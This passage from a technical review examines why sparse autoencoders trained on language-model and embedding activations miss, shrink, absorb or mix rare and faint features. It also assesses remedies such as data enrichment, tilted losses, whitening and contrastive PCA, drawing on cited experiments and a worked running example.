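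| Prevalence proportional to | Guaranteed atoms, m = 16,384 | Guaranteed atoms, m = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i² | 128 | 362 |
| 1/i^1.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1/i^1.1 | 0 | 0 |

With the exponent of 1.1, the tail mass is about 10/m^0.1, in units where the most prevalent atom has prevalence 1. At 131,072 latents the tail mass is still about 3, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the most prevalent atom. It would begin to cover that atom at ten billion latents. C = 1 is only illustrative, and a larger constant weakens the guarantee. With C = 100 and an exponent of 2, the guarantee covers 12 atoms at the smaller size and 36 at the larger.

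Real SAEs should recover many more atoms than the bound guarantees, since the theorem has to hold for any dictionary with a low enough loss. Peng and colleagues found this when they trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions and eight atoms active on each input. Recovery depended on the choice of k, but k didn't have to be exact.

The theorem covers rarity but not faintness. It assumes that the atoms reproduce each activation exactly, without noise. It also assumes that all amplitudes lie between 0 and 1 and that, for any set of active atoms, no region of amplitudes is much more likely than another. No atom can then be consistently much fainter than the rest. A and C have the same prevalence, so the condition is the same for both, although leaving out C adds only a hundredth as much reconstruction error. The theorem doesn't establish a version of the inequality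 that uses energy instead of prevalence, though that would be a natural substitution.

Two atoms must also sometimes occur separately. Another theorem relaxes this requirement for hierarchical features, where a specific feature is active only when a more general one is.

### Tests across size and training data

If the recovery principle holds, a small dictionary's most prevalent directions should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors for 90 million texts. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, and allowed each direction to match only one in the other dictionary.

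In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they fired, instead of by direction, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so many of these matches may be loose, but they aren't due to chance, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

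Directions from larger dictionaries were less likely to persist. At 32,768 latents, 48.5% of Gemini directions and 38.9% of Nemotron directions persisted. Much of this decline reflects instability in training. When Peng and colleagues retrained a Gemini SAE with a different random seed, 87.0% of directions matched at 4,096 latents, but only 54.5% did at 32,768. A larger dictionary adds a long tail of less prevalent directions, many of which don't reappear even when a dictionary of the same size is retrained.

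As predicted, more prevalent directions were more likely to persist. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent direction was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But the measure of prevalence counted only activations above the median for the whole SAE, so a latent that fires often but weakly scores low. This result therefore doesn't separate rarity from faintness.

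A second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts share the atoms that are prevalent in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five sets of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. For each pair of sets, between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched. With PCA, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. One of the five sets contained the other four, so some pairs shared training texts. That overlap alone can't explain the difference between SAEs and PCA, because both were compared on the same pairs.

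But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its directions depend entirely on the covariance of the data, and small changes in the data can rotate components with similar variances. ICA would have been a more informative comparison. Agreement between SAEs also doesn't prove that the shared directions are the model's own features, since two SAEs could learn the same mixture of features. Peng and colleagues suggest studying residual streams next, which is where someone auditing a language model would usually want to look.

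### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had already found, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), that rarer concepts tend to need larger dictionaries. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They then looked for latents specific to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each concept occurred in the training data. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one over its number of live latents, meaning those that ever fired. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents.

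By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. This would happen if m latents covered the m most common concepts and frequency fell in proportion to 1/rank, as word frequencies roughly do. The recovery principle gives no guarantee when prevalences fall that slowly over an infinite list of atoms, so the theory does not establish the observed relation. The rule also depends only on frequency. At one token in 10,000, A and C would both need a dictionary of about 10,000 live latents, even though C's amplitude is much smaller.

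### Benchmarks with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the true features in real activations, so researchers need artificial data to count the ones an SAE misses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each input. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted how many true features each one found.

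Korznikov and colleagues first made all features equally prevalent, so rarity couldn't explain any failure to recover them. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested subsets of its latents to each reconstruct the input on their own.) For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity to the feature was above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

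They then varied prevalence from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and kept the same amplitude distribution for every feature. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most prevalent.

The energy rule explains how a dictionary can reconstruct well while recovering few features. If the 43% that TopK recovers are the most prevalent features, the rarest of them appears in about one input in 1,100, and together they hold nearly 99% of the total energy. The other 57%, which would include A and C, hold the remaining 1% or so. Under the same assumption, the other three designs recover only features that appear in at least roughly one input in 35. Those features hold only a little more than half of the energy, so part of the 71% must come from latents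 that match no true feature.

This test is harsh because the features overlap in direction and are also rare. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features with amplitudes near 1 shift the reading of another feature by about 0.45. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average and amplitudes around 4 to 5. The interference there is smaller, about a fifth of a feature's amplitude, but correlated and hierarchical features make the task harder in other ways.

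The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so at least three-quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. The recovery principle with C = 1 does not guarantee recovery of any feature here, because the 12,288 features in the tail each have a prevalence of at least 0.0005, giving a tail mass of more than 6, while no single feature has a prevalence above 0.4. Yet the best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached a mean F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was compared with the true feature it matched best.

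Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not break their scores down by prevalence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes 35 more SAEs of the same size trained on these data and assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most prevalent features. Even the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench is five times as common as A or C. The recommended 200 million training samples contain about 100,000 examples of it, and its amplitude is close to that of the other features. The benchmark is therefore a better test of crowding and correlation than of extreme rarity, and it hardly tests faintness.

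Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the true labels to train a logistic regression classifier for each of the 4,096 most prevalent features. Like an SAE's encoder, each classifier applies a threshold to a linear reading. The classifiers' mean F1 score was 0.974, which shows how much information the SAEs leave unused.

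## How sparse dictionaries miss or distort rare features

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no latent for a rare feature, the feature stays in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Even when a feature has a latent, the SAE can reconstruct it too weakly or mix it with another feature.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the linear map that best predicts an SAE's error vector from the activation x. They called the map's prediction the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error on held-out activations. If an SAE ignored a whole subspace, the resulting error would be an exact linear function of x, so they take these figures as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain large subspaces. Larger SAEs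 mostly struggled on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of two Gemma models, with L0 fixed, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the total variance. In other layers, that share fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues infer that the features an SAE has not yet learned are mostly in the linear error. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The differences were modest: the SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Gradient pursuit, a slower and more thorough search for the coefficients, cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

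The inference is weaker for rare features. Suppose an SAE reconstructs everything along the direction of feature A from the running example except A itself. The error along that direction is 10 on tokens where A is active and zero elsewhere. A linear map from x can explain only about 1% of that error's variance, because nearly all the variation in x along A's direction is background. A would therefore count as nonlinear error, even though the model represents it along a single direction. A thousand missing features like A would add only 10 to the squared error, about 1.3% of the total variance in 768 dimensions, so a roughly constant nonlinear error could include many of them.

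Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, offer one remedy, called boosting. They train a sequence of SAEs, each on the residual left by the earlier ones, and add their outputs. A latent for A reduces the error by the same amount as before, but it now competes with fewer frequent features for a place. In tests on three language models, they found that ensembles can reconstruct activations better than one SAE with the same total number of latents. Better average reconstruction is only weak evidence that an ensemble has recovered rare features, though, because those features barely affect the average.

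### Coefficients that come out too small

An L1 penalty shrinks each coefficient by λ/2. This shrinkage removes a larger fraction of a faint feature's amplitude than of a strong one's. At λ = 1, A keeps 95% of its amplitude, while B and C keep half. More data cannot correct this, because the penalty moves the optimum. Boosting with the same penalty does not correct it either, because shrinkage leaves λ/2 of each represented feature in the residual, and a new latent lowers the loss only for amplitudes above λ/2.

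TopK SAEs avoid the problem by dropping the penalty. JumpReLU SAEs correct the size of the coefficients but still impose a minimum amplitude. They add a fixed penalty λ for each active latent, whatever its size, and leave any value above the latent's threshold unchanged. Representing an isolated feature changes the loss on an active token from a² to λ, so the feature is worth representing if a exceeds √λ, and its coefficient is then a. With λ = 0.25, the minimum amplitude is 0.5, the same as for an L1 penalty with λ = 1, but representing B now lowers the loss by 0.0075 instead of 0.0025.

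Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which are JumpReLU SAEs, are still about 10% shorter than the original activations. Omitted components could explain this without any shrinkage. If an SAE leaves out components that hold 19% of an activation's squared length and are orthogonal to everything it includes, its reconstruction is 10% shorter.

For faint features, a high threshold causes the opposite error, an overestimate of amplitude. In the earlier TopK example, a perfectly aligned latent for B passes the cutoff only on the few tokens where B is active and the background happens to add about 2 or more. On those tokens its activation averages about 3.3, although B's true amplitude is 1.

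### Absorption

Some features form hierarchies. A text about a dog is also a text about a pet, so whenever the "dog" feature is active, the "pet" feature is too. Let z_pet and z_dog be the two coefficients on such a text, and a_pet and a_dog the two directions. Then for any number μ,

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet − μz_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog + μa_pet).

The terms containing μ cancel, so both sides describe the same activation. If the two coefficients are equal and μ = 1, the coefficient of "pet" becomes zero, and a single latent pointing along a_dog + a_pet represents both features. L0 falls from 2 to 1 on these texts, and if the directions are orthogonal, the L1 total falls from 2 to 1.41 times the common coefficient. The sparsity term therefore favours this solution. Researchers call the result absorption: the "pet" latent no longer activates on dogs, and its activity doesn't show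 that they are missing.

Peng and colleagues use the example of pets, dogs and cats to show how the result depends on the number of latents available. The table shows their example worked out for texts that are half about dogs and half about cats, with orthogonal directions and a mean amplitude of 1. In the last column, the amplitudes vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Latents for the family | Learned directions | Active per text | Squared error, fixed amplitudes | Squared error, varying amplitudes |
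|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pet + ½ dog + ½ cat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | pet + dog; pet + cat | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | pet; dog; cat | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A dictionary with one latent has a working detector for pets in general, but adding a second latent removes it. A third latent can restore the detector, but only if the reduction in error, here 0.04 per text, exceeds the penalty for a second active latent.

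Absorption is hard to notice when the child feature is rare. If the child accounts for 1% of the parent's tokens, the parent's latent loses 1% of its recall, and its F1 score is still about 0.995. The child's latent can have a perfect F1 score even when its direction is 45 degrees off. Deleting that latent from the model's activations would then delete the parent feature as well.

Peng and colleagues observed this pattern for words beginning with "a" in SAEs trained on text embeddings. With 512 latents, the best latent for the letter fired on 96% of words beginning "ab" and 88% of those beginning "ap". With 2,048 latents, these figures fell to 24% and 34%, and separate latents covered the two groups. With 131,072 latents, the general latent reappeared, firing on 95% and 93%. On average across first letters, locations and species names, the two largest dictionaries recovered features best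 at every level of the hierarchy.

However, the number of active latents also rose, from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause. The return of parent features at large width is therefore better evidence for raising L0 than for adding latents.

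Their theory supports recovery of whole families, with some limits. It considers families of one parent and two children, with one child active at a time. A dictionary with m latents recovers all three features in family i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m/3),

where pᵢ is the parent's prevalence, C is a constant, and T(m/3) is the total prevalence of the families beyond the m/3 most prevalent. The guarantee covers when the latents fire but not where they point. The theorem lets a child's coefficient exceed its parent's, which rules out positive values of μ because they would make some coefficients negative. Negative values remain possible, and they change the child's direction without changing when its latent fires. The constant C also cannot be the same however rare a child is within its family, because omitting a child that accounts for one in ten thousand of its parent's appearances adds almost nothing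 to the error.

The nested subsets in a Matryoshka SAE counter absorption. A small subset may contain a "pet" latent but no "dog" latent. Training then encourages the "pet" latent to fire on texts about dogs, because the subset needs it to reconstruct the activations on those texts. However, each small subset is itself a narrow dictionary, and narrow dictionaries tend to mix features.

### Mixing of correlated features

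Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace this mixing to the reconstruction loss. When an SAE has fewer latents than features and some features are correlated, it merges parts of the correlated features into single latents. They call this hedging and report it in toy models and in SAEs trained on language models. Hedging is worse in narrower SAEs, and they suspect it may be a central reason that SAEs do worse than supervised methods. They also use the analysis to propose an improved Matryoshka SAE design.

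When two features often occur together, a single latent can reconstruct them better by mixing their directions than by following one. Suppose two equally rare features have orthogonal directions and amplitude 1, and each is active on half of the other's tokens. Of the tokens with at least one active feature, a third have only the first, a third only the second, and a third both. If a single latent has to cover them, pointing it along one feature leaves an average squared error of 2/3 on these tokens, while pointing it halfway between the two leaves 1/3. If the features never occurred together, both choices would leave 1/2, so mixing them would not reduce the error.

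Rare features are especially exposed to this, because a dictionary whose latents go to the highest-energy features runs out of latents in the rare tail. When a rare companion of a common feature has no latent of its own, the common feature's latent barely changes. If the companion has the same amplitude and is active on 0.5% of the common feature's tokens, the common latent's best direction tilts by about 0.3 degrees, which is far too little to reveal the missing feature.

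In Peng and colleagues' dictionary with 4,096 latents, one latent fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Their dictionary with 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each. This comparison shows that the mixture splits as the dictionary grows. It treats the larger dictionary's latents as the true features, but they could be mixtures too.

**Choosing L0.** A wrong L0, the number of active latents, can also mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a wrong L0 produces correlated directions. Peng and colleagues cite this result and suggest tuning L0 until the directions are closer to orthogonal. Among the latents they selected for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between directions was 0.144 with 32,768 latents and 0.008 with 131,072. The number of active latents also doubled, so the greater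 width may not explain the whole drop. Peng and colleagues also predict that Anthropic's large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet have too few active latents, which would explain their clusters of similar directions, such as those for places around the Golden Gate Bridge.

Raising L0 also has a drawback. If two latents are enough to describe an input but TopK selects three, the third fits whatever remains, including background. When Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 in a dictionary of 4,096, the share of directions that reappeared in every larger dictionary fell from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

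### Latents that never fire

Dead latents, which have permanently stopped firing, leave fewer latents for rare concepts than a dictionary's nominal size suggests. Nearly two-thirds of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. An auxiliary loss can revive silent latents, and Gadgil and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that lower learning rates reduce the number of dead ones.

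Reviving dead latents is risky for extremely rare features, because a correct latent for one of them can look dead. Suppose the training code counts a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in ten million tokens. A perfect latent for a feature that occurs on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of not activating in any given stretch of that length. The auxiliary loss would then train it to reconstruct unrelated errors. A is not at risk, since it occurs about a thousand times in ten million tokens.

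### Latents that change with the random seed

Two SAEs trained on identical data can learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this on Pythia 160M, a small research model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

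SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. Overlap fell with more latents or more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Many unshared latents were interpretable, so a single run misses features that another run would find.

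In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between SAEs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This test was easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions.

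These results are compatible with the persistent directions that Peng and colleagues found across dictionary sizes. In their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, 92% of directions matched across two seeds. At 4,096 latents, the share of directions that reappeared in every larger dictionary was almost the same for both seeds, so there seems to be a stable core of directions.

Unstable latents are rarer on average, but rarity explains only part of the instability. In the GPT-2 experiment, latents that reappeared in at most 5% of runs fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequent latents were shared by all nine SAEs and the least frequent by none, but between those extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. Even 0.18% is 18 times the prevalence of A, so these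 averages are weak evidence about features as rare as A.

The other likely cause is ambiguity. If several features switch on together and their amplitudes form a round cloud, an SAE can rotate the latents that cover them without changing its error, just as independent component analysis can rotate its components. Training with different seeds would then produce different directions within the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues support this with a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE. It worked almost as well on other SAEs, with F1 scores of about 0.7, so unstable latents must occupy similar regions in each run. These regions are large, with an effective dimension of around 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents.

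Removing unstable latents also reduced reconstruction and prediction quality much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower firing rate. Automatically generated explanations tended to describe the unstable latents as responding to substrings and punctuation. We would also expect a genuine rare feature to have a low average impact, so low impact is a poor reason to dismiss an individual latent.

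How best to combine SAEs from different runs depends on whether the goal is reproducibility or keeping rare features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built new SAEs from the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. This selection improves reproducibility but would discard a rare feature that few runs find. To keep such features, we can pool the latents without filtering them. If each run has a 5% chance of finding a feature, 45 independent runs have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Gadgil and colleagues average the outputs of SAEs trained from different seeds. If only one of ten SAEs finds a feature, its direction stays in the pooled dictionary, but it contributes only a tenth of its amplitude to the average.

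### Which errors more data or width can reduce

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on less data came close to the reference in reconstruction, but their individual latents did not closely match the reference's. As training data increased from 5 to 50 million tokens, the share of latents that passed a matching test like Paulo and Belrose's rose from 2% to 29% for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B and from 28% to 47% for a ReLU SAE. Absorption did not consistently improve with more data, and SAEs trained on less data often did better on it than the reference.

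The matching figures may overstate agreement between independent runs. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Different solutions with similar losses are a more likely cause of most of the mismatches than a shortage of examples. In the running example, 5 million tokens contain 500 active tokens for A, enough to estimate its direction to within about 7 degrees. The estimate for B would be equally accurate, and only C's, with an error of about 51 degrees, would fail a cosine test at 0.7.

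| Error | More training data | More latents | What keeps it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted feature | Improves the directions of existing latents | Reduces it | Features below the minimum amplitude are not worth a latent |
| Shrinkage | No effect | No effect | The L1 penalty; TopK and JumpReLU largely remove it |
| Absorption | No consistent effect | Can worsen it unless L0 also rises | The reward for using fewer active latents |
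| Merged correlated features | Little effect expected | Reduces it | Squared error favours a mixture when latents run out |
| Dead latents | Little effect without a way to revive them | May add more dead latents | Silent latents get no gradient from reconstruction |
| Dependence on the seed | Reduces it | Increases it | Several dictionaries fit almost equally well |

A large enough dictionary should find A, because the main obstacle is the number of latents. Adding width or data won't help recover B and C if they are too faint to justify a latent under the sparsity penalty.

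## Directing a dictionary at rare features

Training a dictionary assigns its latents to the features that reduce its loss the most. We can direct the dictionary at a rare feature by changing the data, the loss or the coordinates so that capturing it reduces the loss more. A second dataset can also help identify which variation to ignore. If we can already label examples of the feature, an ordinary classifier may work better than a dictionary.

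### Enriching the training data

Muhamed and colleagues train what they call specialised SAEs. They start from a small seed text on the subject of interest, retrieve similar text from a large corpus, and fine-tune a general SAE on the retrieved text.

In the running example, suppose retrieval raises the prevalence of feature C a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its energy pa² also rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. C then has the same prevalence and amplitude as B, so it also has B's problems. Because its amplitude is still 1, an L1 penalty with λ = 2 still leaves it out. Enrichment works much better for A, whose energy rises from 0.01 to 1.

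Enrichment saves training time, but it doesn't create new examples. If retrieval keeps a fraction q of the corpus and finds a fraction r of the feature's active tokens, prevalence rises by a factor of r/q. A hundredfold rise with r = 0.5 means keeping one token in 200 and losing half of the feature's examples, probably the ones least like the seed.

In their physics experiment, Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a general web corpus. They fine-tuned an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2B for 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 4 million tokens in total. A feature present in 1% of tokens would appear about 41,000 times in that training run, but one present in 0.01% would appear only about 410 times.

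They compared several ways to retrieve text. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, and dense retrieval compares vectors that represent meaning. A third method, TracIn, reranks a shortlist by the dot product of two gradients of the SAE's loss, one on each candidate text and one on the seed. The product is large if a training step on the candidate would also reduce the loss on the seed.

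All of these methods beat further training on all of OpenWebText, judging by how well Gemma predicted physics text when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations. Dense retrieval beat BM25, especially on physics text in a different format, and TracIn gave a further small improvement. Repeated training on the seed improved results on similar papers but worsened them on text in the other format, a sign of overfitting.

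Prediction quality is an average, so rare features have little effect on it. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also measured coverage of rare tokens. For each latent, they found the ten tokens that its decoder direction promotes most strongly in the model's output, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one such list. Training on text selected by dense retrieval covered a noticeably larger share of the rare tokens than training on all of OpenWebText. However, a latent can promote a token without reliably detecting the concept behind it, so coverage is only indirect evidence that rare features were recovered.

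The best-known result for specialised SAEs involves a classifier that predicts profession from short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed SAE latents associated with gender, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession was classified least accurately. The original classifier scored 24.4% by this measure.

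| SAE used to remove gender | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, starting from the cut SAE | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The gain falls from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5 once the classifier is retrained. The results for the cut SAE are more relevant here because they suggest that fine-tuning can replace missing latents. But gender is not a rare feature of biographies, so the experiment is better evidence for matching an SAE to its subject than for recovering rare features.

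Enrichment also makes a detector look more precise than it will be on ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires on half of a feature's active tokens and on 0.1% of other tokens. About 83% of its activations are correct when the feature's prevalence is 0.01, but only 5% are correct when it is 0.0001.

Fine-tuning can also overwrite latents that rarely activate on the new text. Gadgil and colleagues describe an existing method, SAE Boost, that avoids this by leaving the general SAE unchanged and training a second SAE on the first one's errors in the chosen subject.

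### Tilting the loss

Instead of changing the data, we can give more weight to the tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Tilted empirical risk minimisation replaces this average with

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(tLᵢ)],

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples in the batch, and t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch.

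The gradient of this expression is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with weights proportional to exp(tLᵢ). Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 2. Ordinary training gives the high-loss token 1% of the weight, while a tilt of 5 gives it 60%. If its loss is high because the dictionary lacks a rare feature, the larger weight pushes training more strongly toward adding that feature.

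Tilting helps strong features much more than faint ones. Suppose the dictionary reconstructs almost none of the Gaussian background in the running example. With a tilt of 0.02, tokens with A active get about eight times their usual weight relative to the rest, but tokens with C active get only about 2% more than usual. With a tilt of 0.2, tokens with C active get about 40% more than usual. But at that tilt, a background token whose squared length is one standard deviation above average gets 2,500 times the weight of one with average squared length, so the longest background vectors dominate training. On real activations, massive activations or corrupted text could dominate instead.

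Muhamed and colleagues tested an extreme tilt of 10⁹, which in effect trains only on the worst example in each batch, on a small model trained on children's stories. It reduced the maximum error and the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. The SAE had just 64 latents with 16 active at a time, so we can infer little from this test about a large, sparse dictionary.

Muhamed and colleagues also applied tilting to the physics SAE, and coverage of rare tokens increased with the tilt. Its latents fired more broadly, which they describe as trading precision for recall. A latent shared by several rare concepts can reduce the worst errors on all of them without matching any one exactly. Such a latent could flag unusual text for review, but deleting it would affect several concepts at once. They warn that large tilts can make training slower and numerically unstable.

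### Whitening the activations

Whitening can amplify a feature that lies along a direction with little background variance. If the background variance along an axis is 0.01, whitening multiplies a feature's amplitude along that axis by 10 and its energy by 100. Unlike enrichment, whitening raises the amplitude itself, so it can lift a feature above the minimum amplitude that a sparsity penalty imposes.

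However, the noise along that axis grows by the same factor. Whitening also rescales axes that contain only noise to unit variance, and the dictionary may then use latents to represent that noise.

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. With TopK SAEs, whitening raised the accuracy of single-latent classifiers from 75.4% to 80.9% but lowered explained variance from 83.7% to 79.4%. Two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts showed no significant change. With ReLU SAEs, whitening improved all three measures of interpretability. The TopK comparison is more reliable because k fixes the number of active latents, whereas the same L1 penalty can produce different sparsity with and without whitening.

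These gains don't show that whitening recovered faint features, because Sarawatula and Klindt undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss. A feature therefore saved only its original energy. They computed the sparsity penalty in the whitened coordinates, which can make matters worse for features along low-variance axes. If decoder directions have unit length after whitening, a feature along an axis with background standard deviation σ contributes σf to the original activation. Its loss on an active token is

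(a − σf)² + λf,

so it is worth representing only if a exceeds λ/(2σ). With λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the minimum amplitude is 5, compared with 0.5 without whitening. If the reconstruction loss also used whitened coordinates, the minimum would be 0.05. Changing λ shifts these thresholds, but a loss computed after undoing the whitening always sets a higher minimum for axes with less variance.

Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that whitening may direct latents towards noise. The whitening transform also contains sampling error, because they estimated it from 32,768 tokens for Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction and the tokens were independent, the estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.54 to 1.60.

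A milder option is to remove only the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained. The total variance explained would therefore barely change if the SAE gained or lost a rare feature.

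They removed the first component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside the component by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. In affected models, the latents whose removal most harmed prediction became much more reproducible across random seeds. But across the whole dictionary, the share of reproducible latents stayed between 44% and 68%, so removing the component did not stabilise most of the remaining latents.

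Delisle and Tan also tried whitening and got a similar improvement for Qwen. But to keep the calculation stable, they added one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue. Qwen's components after the first together hold only about 0.12% of the variance, so at most about a dozen of them can have more variance than this added constant. Whitening therefore mainly shrank the dominant direction and left most of the others with their original relative sizes, so the experiment did not test the effect of equalising them.

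### Subtracting a reference dataset

Contrastive PCA looks for directions with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, compute the leading eigenvectors of

C_target − αC_background,

where each C is a covariance matrix and α controls how much background to subtract. In one example, they placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA found mostly patterns in the grass. After they subtracted the covariance of other grass photographs with α = 2, the digits formed two clusters.

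The method works here because the background contains the unwanted variation but none of the digits. The two datasets need similar covariance, but they don't need to share any photographs. A matching background is harder to find for a language model's activations. If the target is physics papers and the background is general web text, features for mathematical notation may stand out as much as features for rare physical concepts. The method will also remove any feature that is equally common in both datasets.

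Subtraction also turns sampling error into false directions. In *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated two datasets whose real differences were in low-variance dimensions. With 1,000 samples, errors in the high-variance dimensions were larger than these differences. Setting α = 2 recovered the dimensions enriched in the first dataset, but other values gave answers that looked just as plausible. Values above 1 also made the largest shared dimensions look more prominent in the second dataset.

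The same problem occurred with photographs of faces. The target set contained happy and angry expressions, and the background set contained neutral photographs of the same people. Setting α to 0.2 separated people by skin colour, while setting it to 1.7 separated the expressions, although the clusters were less clear. Someone without labels could easily have chosen the skin-colour result by mistake.

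De Oliveira and colleagues remove α by maximising the relative difference in variance, (target − background)/(target + background). Sampling error grows with variance, so dividing by the sum keeps high-variance directions from being selected only because their errors are larger. Like whitening, this division can become unstable when the denominator is close to zero.

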